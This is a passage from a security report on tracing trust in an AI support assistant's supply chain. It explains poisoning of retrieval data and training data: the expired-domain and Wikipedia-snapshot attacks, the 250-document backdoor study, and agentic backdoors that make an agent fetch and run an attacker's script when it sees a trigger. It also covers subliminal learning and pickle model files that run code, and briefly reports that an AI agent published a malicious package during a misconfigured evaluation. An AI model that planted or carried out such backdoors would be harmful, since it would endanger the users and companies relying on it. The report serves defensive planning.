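Most of the attacks described here assume that the attacker can add text to the database and knows the question in advance. Knowing the question is a common assumption, but far from universal. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences. In 33 of the attack papers the attacker has fixed targets, and in the other 31 the attacker aims at unknown future questions or tries to extract whatever is available. Only 2 of the defence papers address these broader attacks.

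An attacker can easily predict what people will ask a support assistant. Customers ask about refunds, passwords and delivery every day, and the attacker can find the usual wording on the company's own help pages. A question that one employee asks once a year is much harder to predict.

The attacker's ability to write to the database varies more. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. Anybody can publish a page on the open web, but getting it into a search engine's top results may take much more work than outranking a few hundred passages in a laboratory. On a staff wiki, the attacker needs a login or a customer's message that staff will paste into a page.

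Experiments on live systems are scarcer, partly for ethical reasons. Lu and colleagues kept their documents out of public search engines and working products because strangers might have believed them. But there is some evidence from systems in use that one bad source can be enough to cause an error, even without an attack. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit.

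The voting example suggests that a planted text is most likely to work when few genuine documents contain the answer. On the open web, that is probably the case mainly for obscure topics, but a company's internal facts usually appear in only a few documents. The laboratory success rates probably don't apply to a live web search, but they may be a fair guide to a small internal wiki that an attacker can edit.

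### What to check in a data source

Xu and colleagues counted 42 attacks that plant material in the knowledge source but only 4 defences that control or record what goes into it. Yet a company has the most control there. For the assistant's wiki, the analyst should start with everyone who can write to it, including people whose words others copy into it. The company could let the assistant read only pages that an editor has approved. If that is too slow for the whole wiki, it could apply the rule only to pages about payments, contact addresses and proof of identity.

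Next she should find out how anyone would notice a false change. The wiki should record who made each edit and notify the owner of any sensitive page. The assistant should also save the exact passages it read for each answer. When a customer reports a wrong answer, an employee can then read five passages, find the false one and look up every other answer that used it. This requires no special tool, and it works for a single planted document. The company can test this by adding a harmless false fact to a copy of the wiki and timing how long the staff take to find it.

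A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Two wiki pages that staff wrote from the same customer's email count as one source. If two sources each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about a fact, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1 per cent of the time. If one copies from the other, both will be wrong up to 10 per cent of the time, and their agreement will make the error look more credible.

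It can be hard to see that one source of data depends on another. A browser checks a site's certificate partly in case DNS has given it the wrong address. But Hubert and van Mook point out that some certificate authorities confirmed who owned a domain only by sending an email, and mail servers use DNS to find where to deliver email. An attacker who controlled the DNS replies that an authority received could obtain a real certificate for someone else's domain. To find such links, the analyst can ask what single change would make both sources wrong, and who could make it.

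If independent sources disagree, the assistant should pass the question to a person, because a model may choose the more convincing account over the correct one. Some facts shouldn't come from retrieval at all. The auditor's address, for example, belongs in a short list that can change only when two named employees approve, and the program that sends the mail should read the address from that list.

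## Tracing what a model learned from: training data, parent models and model files

If somebody plants a false page in the support assistant's wiki, an employee can delete it and rebuild the index. The effect of false training data is harder to undo because it remains in the model's weights even if somebody later corrects the source. A web page that was false for one afternoon in March can still influence a model that a company buys in November. To undo the effect, the developer has to train the model further or start again from clean data.

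The assistant's trust map leaves out the model's weights, the texts the developer trained them on, any other models that wrote some of those texts, and the file that contains the weights. The analyst should add all of these.

### Back doors in models

A model has a back door if it behaves normally except when a trigger appears in its input. The trigger may be a rare string of characters or an ordinary phrase. A coding assistant with a back door might write sound code except when a project mentions a certain bank. An attacker can create a back door by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour he wants. Training improves the model's predictions on those examples too, so the model learns the link.

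Researchers measure a back door in three ways. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that get a normal response. Near-trigger accuracy is the share that get a normal response among inputs containing something similar to the trigger, but not the trigger itself. If all three are high, the attack works and ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it.

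### Buying expired domains and timing Wikipedia edits

An attacker first has to get material into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an outsider could have done this in 2022 and 2023.

The maintainers of some large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. When the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and decide what later downloaders receive from every address on that domain.

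LAION-400M lists 408 million images, and 0.71 per cent of them were on expired domains. Not all of those domains were for sale, but for $60 a year an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01 per cent of the dataset, or about 41,000 images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in the meantime.

Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains listed in each of ten datasets and recorded who requested images from them. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no images. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 per cent) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model put a chosen image in the attacker's category 60 per cent of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none.

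Their second attack used Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and volunteers may not revert a malicious edit before a snapshot copies it. In 2022 the snapshot program copied English articles in a fixed order at a steady rate, starting on the 1st and 20th of each month. An attacker could therefore predict to within about an hour when it would copy a given article, and roughly 32 per cent of reversions took longer than that. From these figures Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of articles. They made no edits, and they expected rate limits and blocked accounts to keep a real attacker below that figure. Zou and colleagues cite the 6.5 per cent estimate for poisoned retrieval.

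Six of the image datasets now publish a hash of each image, and the most popular download tool can check them. The check prevents the expired-domain attack, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. One dataset from 2018 had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer who required matching hashes would lose 62 per cent of the images still available, which is a strong reason to leave the check off. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

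Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, copy articles into its snapshots in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness.

### The 250-document study

Researchers studying poisoning used to assume that the attacker controls some percentage of the training data. This made large models seem safer, because even a small percentage of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. To test the assumption, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of them, including all the largest, were trained on 20 tokens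 of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. For the largest models, this came to 260 billion tokens. The other half were smaller models trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The intended effect was harmless, since the trigger would only make the model write gibberish.

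The measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the rise at the end of training was over 200 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 1,680 each. That is 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion tokens that a 600-million-parameter model read. If the attacker needed the same percentage for every model, the number of documents would be

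documents = 0.000035 × training tokens / 1,680.

| Training tokens | Documents needed at a fixed percentage | Documents needed at a fixed count |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion | about 5,400 | 250 |
| 10 trillion | about 208,000 | 250 |

The second row matches the 13-billion-parameter models, for which 250 documents were enough. The last row extrapolates far beyond anything in the study.

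Two other back doors gave similar results. One made an existing model switch from English to German. The other, planted during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), made Llama 3.1 obey harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. For this second back door, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that the result is less useful to attackers than it looks, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the training data, and one who could guarantee a single page could make it longer. The claim about longer pages is doubtful. In the German experiment, poisoned examples were less effective when many of them came in the same training step, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned text. If so, one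 very long page might not replace 250 poisoned pages of ordinary length.

### Getting 250 documents into the data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They then put planted text in place of real comments in the saved pages. The program that extracts a page's text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those got through the filters that remove junk and foreign languages. The chance for a random page is therefore

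0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013,

or 0.13 per cent. To get 250 comments into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with a program that posts automatically.

But the 250 planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, while the 250 documents in the earlier study were roughly thirty times as long. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. The researchers posted nothing on real sites, where spam controls would block some comments, and they tested only one developer's filters.

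### Larger models, harmful behaviour and later training

Souly and colleagues left open whether the fixed count holds for larger models and for more harmful behaviour. They also did not test whether a back door survives the later training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. In their German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the back door.

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The developers deliberately planted harmless triggers of three Latin words in the training data. When a prompt contained a trigger, the largest model, with 24 billion parameters, switched to French or German about 99 per cent of the time. A back door can therefore survive being diluted in trillions of tokens. But the developers used 25,600 examples for each trigger, about a hundred times as many as Souly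 and colleagues needed, so their result doesn't show that 250 examples would be enough.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether harmful behaviour survives later training. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text with some poisoned data mixed in. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website whenever a trigger appeared. The attacker can change that script at any time, so he doesn't have to decide during training what the back door will do.

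One trigger was a string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths would occur naturally on Anthropic's machines, so the attacker would not have to do anything after training.

Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant runs the command. Others were written like manuals or change logs and stated that the command goes with the trigger. The plain statements worked much better. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training replaces a model's habits in conversation but doesn't correct a planted fact. These were the results for plain statements after all the later training:

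| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages count a request as a success for the attacker if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 tries. If all requests were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 8 per cent per try would produce the highest figure, since 1 − 0.92³² is about 93 per cent. Even that rate is serious for an agent that handles hundreds of requests a day.

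The poison made up 0.1 per cent of the data, or about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string and the largest model, and the attack succeeded on 1.4 per cent of requests. That figure comes from a single run, and results varied a good deal between runs. With the full amount of poison, one run reached 20 per cent, while the average of three was 10.5 per cent. The experiments show that a harmful back door can survive ordinary later training, but they do not show that a few hundred documents are enough to plant one.

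Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size when they planted a preference instead of a back door. Their poisoned text favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised the share of comparisons that favoured the chosen company by 19.0 percentage points, but this effect fell to 2.6 points after the model was trained to follow instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect. A preference may fade because it affects ordinary answers, which later training adjusts, whereas a rare trigger hardly ever appears in later training, so the response to it goes uncorrected. But the two experiments also used different data and measures of success, so this explanation is only a guess.

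Developers have no dependable way to remove a back door they don't know about. According to *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), it is still unknown how to remove one effectively from a deployed model that learned it in fine-tuning. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) pursues the idea that training known back doors out of a model may also remove unknown ones.

### Parent models

Developers often start from another developer's weights and train them further, so the new model inherits whatever those weights contain. Hu and colleagues planted a back door in a model, and it survived when they fine-tuned the model on clean data, much as a company might fine-tune a downloaded base model on its own clean data.

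A developer can also train a new model, the student, on text written by another model, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher's traits can pass to the student through text that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. A researcher tells the teacher, for example, that it is obsessed with cats, has it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tunes the student on those numbers alone. The student sometimes starts to write about cats, although anyone who checked its training data would have seen only numbers.

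The effect depends on the student and teacher sharing a base model. Cloud and colleagues generally found no transfer between models with different bases. They also proved that if both start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. The same weights produce the student's numbers and its other behaviour, so changes that bring its numbers closer to the teacher's also bring its other behaviour closer. As with Thompson's compiler, a fault can pass from one model to the next without appearing in anything a reviewer reads.

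Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, developers who retrain all the weights face less risk. Cloud and colleagues' results for OpenAI's models can't easily settle this, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

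A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a teacher built on a different base model from the student's. The student will still learn any faults that are visible in the teacher's text, such as wrong answers or insecure code, but ordinary checks may find those.

### Model files that run code

Many model files contain more than numerical weights, which can make them dangerous to load. Pickle, a common Python format for saving data, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and some of these instructions call functions by name. These functions normally create lists or arrays, but an attacker can name one that runs a system command instead. The command runs when somebody loads the file, before the model is used, and with all the permissions of the program that loads it.

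Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, introduced a format called safetensors to prevent this. A safetensors file contains a table of names, sizes and positions, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file.

*PickleBall* (2025) tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads until March 2025 and found that models in the older pickle format were still common and their monthly downloads were increasing. Owners who converted a model to safetensors often kept the pickle file beside it, so a program with an old setting could keep loading the dangerous copy. Hugging Face offers a tool that converts models automatically, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that some developers got errors when loading converted models or found that they performed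 worse. Both studies are more than a year old, so the balance between the formats may have shifted.

The support assistant's company can refuse pickle files. If it needs a model that exists only in that format, it should convert the file on an isolated machine that holds no credentials, because converting a pickle file normally means loading it once. It should also check for Python programs stored beside the weights, since some models need these to run and storing the weights as safetensors doesn't make the programs safe.

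### What a scan can't find in the weights

File scanners look for dangerous instructions, such as a call to a function that opens a network connection. They can't find a back door that a model has learned, because the back door is stored in the model's weights, which are just numbers. Converting a poisoned model to safetensors, a format that doesn't carry executable code, makes the file safe to load but leaves the back door in place.

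Ordinary tests of ability don't help detect poisoning either. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of standard tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3 per cent. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the attacker's command.

Testers might see the back door at work if they used the trigger, but they are unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If an attacker picks three words from a list of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences (10,000³), and trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take nearly 32 years. Close guesses are little help, since Souly and colleagues' models usually behaved normally when given a string that only resembled the trigger.

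A trigger aimed at a particular company is easier to guess. The company can run its agent on an isolated machine, give it requests that contain the company's name, file paths and products, and record every command the agent tries to run. The company should repeat each request many times, because a back door may work only occasionally.

### What a buyer can check

The table assumes that the buyer downloads the weights.

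| Question | What the buyer can check | What the buyer can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the developer released? | Whether its hash matches the published one | Whether someone had tampered with the weights before the developer published the hash |
| Does loading it run code? | The file's format, and any programs stored beside it | Little, if the format is safe and there are no programs |
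| Does the model behave properly? | Its answers and actions on the buyer's own tests | What it does when it sees a trigger that nobody has tried |
| What did it learn from? | The training data, if the developer has published it | Whether that is all the data, and exactly what the developer used |
| Which models is it based on? | The developer's list of base models and teachers | Whether the list is complete |

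A company that uses a model hosted on the developer's servers can check even less. It never receives the model file, so it can't compare hashes, and it relies on the developer to tell it when the weights change.

Some developers publish nearly everything about a model, as Gaperon's did when they released its training data, code and weights. A buyer can then search the data for suspicious text, but would have trouble recognising documents like Hu and colleagues' fake manuals among trillions of tokens. To confirm that the weights came from that data, the buyer would have to repeat the training, which would cost about as much as the original run and probably wouldn't produce an identical file. Graf and colleagues point out that openness also helps attackers, who can test their text against the published filters before planting it.

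For most models, then, the buyer has to take the developer's word for what the training data contained and how well it was screened. The support assistant's analyst can't estimate what it would cost an attacker to poison the model, so she should enter it as unknown. She can still limit the damage. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run and giving it as few permissions as possible. A program outside the model that blocks it from sending customer records to unknown addresses will work whether a stranger's email or a back door triggered the attempt.

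## Deciding which links to protect first, and when the analysis is complete

The support assistant's trust map now runs from strangers' email to the model's weights, and the company can't protect everything on it at once. Before ranking the entries, the analyst should look at how attackers usually get into companies, because after a month spent on packages and planted documents, she may have forgotten about an unpatched server.

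### How often attackers come in through a third party

Verizon, an American telecommunications company, publishes the best-known breach statistics in its annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), using data from almost a hundred contributors. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers the year to 31 October 2025. The figures below come from the *2026 DBIR Executive Summary*, which draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches.

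| What happened | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| A third party was involved | 48% |
| The attacker got in through an exploited flaw | 31% |
| The attacker got in by phishing | 16% |
| The attacker got in with stolen credentials | 13% |
| The attacker got in by pretexting (winning someone's trust with a false story) | 6% |

The last four rows describe how the attacker first got in and exclude breaches that began with an employee's error or misuse. The third-party row is a separate measure that overlaps with them. If a thief logs in to a payroll provider with a stolen password and copies its customers' data, the breach can count in both the third-party row and one of the last four.

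The 13 per cent for stolen credentials is down from 22 per cent a year earlier, partly because Verizon now counts pretexting separately, according to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports from the same data that attackers abuse credentials at some point in 39 per cent of breaches. That figure is fairer to compare with the 48 per cent, since neither is limited to how the attacker first got in.

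Verizon defines a third-party breach broadly. The vendor may have supplied the software that the attacker exploited, stored the victim's data, or had a connection into the victim's network. Alex Pinto, who leads the research, said the previous edition's figure "includes software vulnerabilities", because a company's choice of vendor affects whether it is vulnerable (Security Management, *Verizon 2025 DBIR*, 2025).

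If a company fails to patch a firewall it bought and an attacker breaks in through the flaw, Verizon can count that as a third-party breach. In this report's terms it is a direct attack, because nobody tampered with anything the firewall relied on. If every breach that began with an exploited flaw counted as third-party for this reason alone, removing those breaches would leave a third-party share of 48 − 31 = 17 per cent, though the two percentages have slightly different bases. Some of the remaining breaches would be thefts in which the attacker used the victim's own stolen password to reach data that a vendor stored.

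Verizon's figures for separate industries also suggest that exploited flaws account for much of the third-party total. The share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw was 20 per cent in healthcare, 22 in finance, 34 in education and 38 in manufacturing. The share involving a third party rises in the same order, at 32, 34, 40 and 61 per cent. Four industries are weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if many breaches involved both an exploited flaw and a third party.

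Counting victims instead of breaches gives a higher figure. Coker (2026), in *Attacks on Tech Firms Behind Most Third-Party Data Breach Victims*, reports that the consultancy Kroll linked 69 per cent of the past year's breach victims to a third party. One breach at a payroll provider that exposes a million people adds more victims than a thousand breaches that expose 500 each, so this figure mainly shows that third-party breaches are large.

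Official European figures are harder to compare. ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gives 77.8 per cent for phishing and 60.4 per cent for exploited flaws, but these are apparently shares of different totals, and its summary has no figure for supply-chain attacks. More than half of the 8,257 incidents it recorded in 2025 were floods of traffic meant to take a website offline. But Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026) cites a case from ENISA's analysis in which ransomware at a single Swedish IT supplier affected around 200 municipalities and regional authorities.

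CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, handled nine significant incidents in 2025. Seven began with attackers exploiting a flaw in internet-facing software, according to its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*.

Attackers often go through something the victim trusts, but these figures don't show that they usually do. Counting phishing and stolen passwords as abuses of trust could produce a majority, but the claim would then cover nearly everything except exploited flaws. A stronger reason to trace indirect routes is the number of victims an attacker can reach through each one. A company that has not patched its internet-facing servers should do so before tracing these routes.

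### Choosing controls for the support assistant

Base rates describe the average company, but the support assistant has its own weak points, so the analyst estimated how much work each route would take an attacker. The invented figures were 60 days through the host machine, 30 through the scanner, 25 through a package, 2 through the wiki and half a day through email. As before, only the route that takes the least work counts, which here is email.

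Suppose the company starts with its build pipeline, because its engineers know it best. They pin every package and isolate the scanner, which triples the effort needed to attack through either one. The attacker still needs only half a day, because he planned to get in by email, and these changes don't affect that route.

The company could instead stop the assistant from sending mail outside the company once it has read a message from outside. The program around the model enforces this, whatever the model writes. An attacker who emails the assistant must then find another way to get the records out, which the analyst estimates would take 40 days. The assistant can still draft replies to customers, but a person has to send them. This slows support down, and if staff send drafts without reading them, the original route takes almost as little effort as before. The block must also cover any text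 derived from an outside message, as CaMeL's tags do, because a saved summary of a stranger's email is no safer for the assistant to read the next morning than the email itself.

The fastest route now takes an attacker 2 days. The rule treats wiki pages as text from inside the company, so an attacker with an employee's login can plant an instruction there and the assistant will still send the mail. The company therefore lets the assistant read only pages that one of a few named editors has approved. The attacker then has to take over an editor's account or get an editor to approve a false page, so the wiki route takes 20 days.

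| Controls | Host | Scanner | Package | Wiki | Email | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hardened pipeline | 60 | 90 | 75 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wiki restriction | 60 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mail rule | 60 | 30 | 25 | 2 | 40 | 2 |
| Mail rule and wiki restriction | 60 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| All three | 60 | 90 | 75 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

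The wiki restriction adds nothing to this attacker's work until the mail rule is in place, and then it multiplies that work by ten. Hardening the pipeline never changes the last column, but the company should still do it because someone who hijacks a popular package will take any victim. Neither the mail rule nor the wiki restriction affects that attacker.

The map also has no number for one entry, the model's weights. The company has no way to find out whether an attacker could poison the model in less than 20 days, which would make the true minimum lower. It can still choose a control that doesn't depend on the answer. For example, the database could release only one customer's records in each conversation, after ordinary software has verified that customer's identity. The database has to enforce this limit, because a malicious package inside the assistant could switch off a check in the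 assistant's code.

### If the harm or the costs are different

The ranking holds for only one harm. Here are the original estimates again, alongside estimates for two other harms. A dash means the route doesn't lead to that harm.

| Harm | Host | Scanner | Package | Wiki | Email | Protect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records reach an outsider | 60 | 30 | 25 | 2 | 0.5 | Email |
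| Customers are told to pay into a thief's account | 60 | 30 | 25 | 2 | – | Wiki |
| A thief gets the pipeline's publishing credentials | – | 30 | 25 | – | – | Package |

A thief who emails the assistant a false account number affects only the reply he gets, unless an employee pastes his message into the wiki. The mail rule doesn't protect against a false wiki page, because the assistant gives the wrong number in an ordinary answer. For the publishing credentials, the engineers who wanted to start with the pipeline were right.

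The effort estimates are guesses, so the analyst should check what happens if one of them is wrong by a factor of ten. Before any controls are added, the choice of which link to protect first hardly changes. The wiki comes first if email is ten times as hard, as the earlier calculation showed, or if the wiki takes only 0.2 days. Email is still the easiest route if the package takes 2.5 days, the scanner 3 or the host 6. Whichever single estimate is wrong, the company should start with email or the wiki, and it already planned to protect both. The package could come first only if several estimates were badly wrong at once.

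With the mail rule and the wiki restriction in place, the estimates run from 20 to 60 days. If any one of them is ten times too high, that route is actually the shortest, so the analyst can no longer tell which route is weakest. She could choose the next control by price, or replace a guess with a measurement by asking a colleague to try to get a false page past the wiki's editors.

### Four strategies and their weaknesses

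Most advice about protecting links follows one of four strategies: relying on fewer things, requiring two independent failures before an attack can succeed, limiting the damage from any one failure, or detecting failures and recovering from them.

Relying on fewer things is the only strategy that removes work as well as risk. With the invented risk used earlier, 0.1 per cent per package per year, cutting an application from 500 packages to 100 lowers the yearly chance of at least one compromise from 39 to 9.5 per cent. But somebody has to replace what the removed packages did, and a team that writes its own encryption code will probably do it worse than the library's developers. Reducing the number of suppliers also concentrates the risk. Each of the 200 Swedish authorities may have chosen sensibly when it picked an established supplier, but because they shared that supplier, the attackers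 reached all of them at once.

Requiring an attacker to get past two controls works well when the controls fail independently. If each fails 10 per cent of the time, both fail only 1 per cent of the time. But if a shared cause, such as a stolen administrator's account that can switch off both controls, accounts for 2 of those 10 percentage points, the chance that both fail rises to about 2.7 per cent. Adding a third control that the same account can switch off lowers the chance only to about 2.1 per cent, and adding more such controls can't bring it below 2. In October LiteLLM required two engineers for a release, but the attacker had both engineers' tokens from a single intrusion.

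The damage limit on the assistant's database helps in a different way, by making the attack less worthwhile. Suppose a thief could sell the whole database for $10,000 and values a day of his own work at $500. He profits from any attack that takes less than 20 days. If one attack yields only a hundredth of the records, it earns $100, which is less than the $250 worth of time he spent on the original email. He can reuse a working email with little extra work, though, so the company also needs to limit the number of lookups per day. TechTarget quotes Verizon's finding that many third-party incidents resulted from weak authentication or excessive permissions, which suggests that companies often neglect this strategy, perhaps because tight permissions annoy people every day and an attack may never happen.

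Detection and recovery are the only protection against a route missing from the map. They work much better against an outage, which ends once service is restored, than against a leak, because nobody can recall a stolen record. They also depend on people acting on what detection finds. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of actively exploited vulnerabilities, and that the median time to fully fix one had risen from 32 days to 43.

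After the mail rule, a damage limit is the best protection to add for the assistant, because it works even if the analyst has misjudged the attack routes. If the harm can be reversed, good backups and a practised recovery process may be more useful than any of the other three.

### Zero trust

Zero trust is a security design in which being on the company's network does not by itself give a user or machine access. The standard description is *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), Special Publication 800-207 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When an employee tries to open a file from a laptop, an enforcement point intercepts the request. A policy engine decides whether to allow it based on the user's identity, the state of the laptop and the company's rules. A policy administrator then sends the enforcement point a command to open or refuse the connection.

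On an older network, an attacker who controlled one printer could often connect to the customer database because both were inside the firewall. Under zero trust, the printer would need its own permission to connect, which nobody has a reason to give it.

Critics are right that the name "zero trust" is misleading. The design still relies on the identity provider that checks logins, on the policy engine, and on whoever writes the policies. An attacker who controls the identity provider can pass as any employee. NIST's publication on the design lists subversion of the decision process and stolen credentials among the remaining threats, and recommends logging every change to the policy components. A company that adopts the design stops relying on every machine in the building and relies instead on a few services that it can watch closely. That is usually an improvement, but all of those services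 belong on the trust map.

For the support assistant, zero trust would make the host and the database harder to reach, but it would do little to stop attacks through the wiki or email. A contractor who edits a page with his own login passes every check, and the policy engine doesn't test whether his edit contains an instruction to a language model.

### How AI changes attackers' costs

Every number on the map depends on how much effort the attacker needs, and AI reduces some of that effort. In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* linked four compromises of npm packages to one group, with medium confidence. The group put a malicious file into a little-used package, typo-crypto, in March 2025, probably as a rehearsal. It then compromised debug and chalk in September 2025 and axios, which has more than 100 million downloads a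 week, in March 2026. To compromise debug, chalk and axios, it deceived a maintainer into giving it access. The security firm Wiz estimated that the debug and chalk attack affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

Cybersecurity Help's *Mastra AI supply chain attack linked to North Korean hackers* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed the same group for malicious updates to more than 140 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents.

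AWS's remarks on AI are about attackers in general, and it doesn't claim that the group used AI in its four attacks. Reviewers used to recognise many malicious packages by their broken English, thin documentation or copied code, but a language model can now supply fluent documentation, a plausible history and an invented maintainer. It can also rewrite the malware for each victim, so a scanner that looks for known code finds no match. AWS expects attackers to hide instructions in packages for the AI systems that review them, which would make those systems confused deputies too.

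The best data on how attackers use AI come from a joint study by Verizon and Anthropic, described in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026). The study covered 793 attackers Anthropic caught misusing its Claude models between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker sought help with about 15 known techniques. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations of AI-assisted malware involved a technique with at most one known example. So in that period, AI mostly made familiar attacks easier. But the study covers only attackers caught misusing one company's models, and developers have released much stronger models since.

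In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that in at least one test that year, an AI agent had published a malicious package to a public registry and outsiders' machines had run it. The agent was taking part in a misconfigured security evaluation, so the case is weak evidence of how often criminals manage the same thing, but it does show that a person need not carry out every step of such an attack.

AI can reduce the work an attack requires without reducing the time it takes. The contributor who planted the xz back door spent more than two years earning trust. If maintaining a false identity takes an hour a week, two years of it takes 104 hours, or 13 working days. If a language model writes the messages and patches and the attacker spends five minutes a week checking them, it takes him under nine hours. He still has to wait two years, but he can run a dozen identities at once. The analyst should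 therefore record days of work and elapsed time separately, because the first may fall by a factor of ten while the second stays the same.

Finding flaws is also getting easier. Verizon's *Vulnerability Exploitation Top Breach Entry Point, 2026 Industry-Wide DBIR Finds* (2026) claims that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours, and Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reports a similar warning from ENISA. If AI cut the effort needed to break into the assistant's host from 60 days to 6, the host would become the easiest route, ahead of the wiki at 20 days. A company that had spent its whole budget on the indirect routes would then have to go back to patching.

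### When to stop

An analyst can always find one more supplier to trace, so she needs a reason to stop other than running out of time.

One reason to stop is that no known route is worth an attacker's trouble. By the thief's figures above, a route stops being worth it at 20 days of work if he can take the whole database. The assistant's quickest route takes exactly 20 days, which leaves no margin for error, and the estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, so the company should add the damage limit before it stops. This rule fails against attackers who don't work for profit, such as a government that wants one particular customer's records and may spend a year getting them.

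The analysis can also stop when the next control would cost more than it saves. If a control costs $8,000 a year and a breach would cost the company $200,000, the control has to cut the yearly chance of a breach by at least 4 percentage points to be worth buying. Few people can estimate that chance to within 4 points, so the rule is only useful for rejecting controls that are obviously too expensive.

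Neither rule helps if the list of routes is short because the analyst overlooked some. Two analysts who work separately can estimate how many they have both missed, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. If one finds 20 threats, the other finds 18, and 9 are on both lists, then the second analyst found 9 of the first one's 20, or 45 per cent. If she found the same share of all the threats, the total is

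20 × 18 / 9 = 40.

Together the two analysts have found 29 of an estimated 40 links, so about 11 are missing and they should continue. If 17 of the 18 links on the shorter list had also been on the other, the estimate would be 21.2, and their merged list of 21 would be nearly complete. The estimate depends on the analysts missing links independently. Two people with the same training will overlook the same links, which makes the estimate too low, so the second analyst should come from another team.

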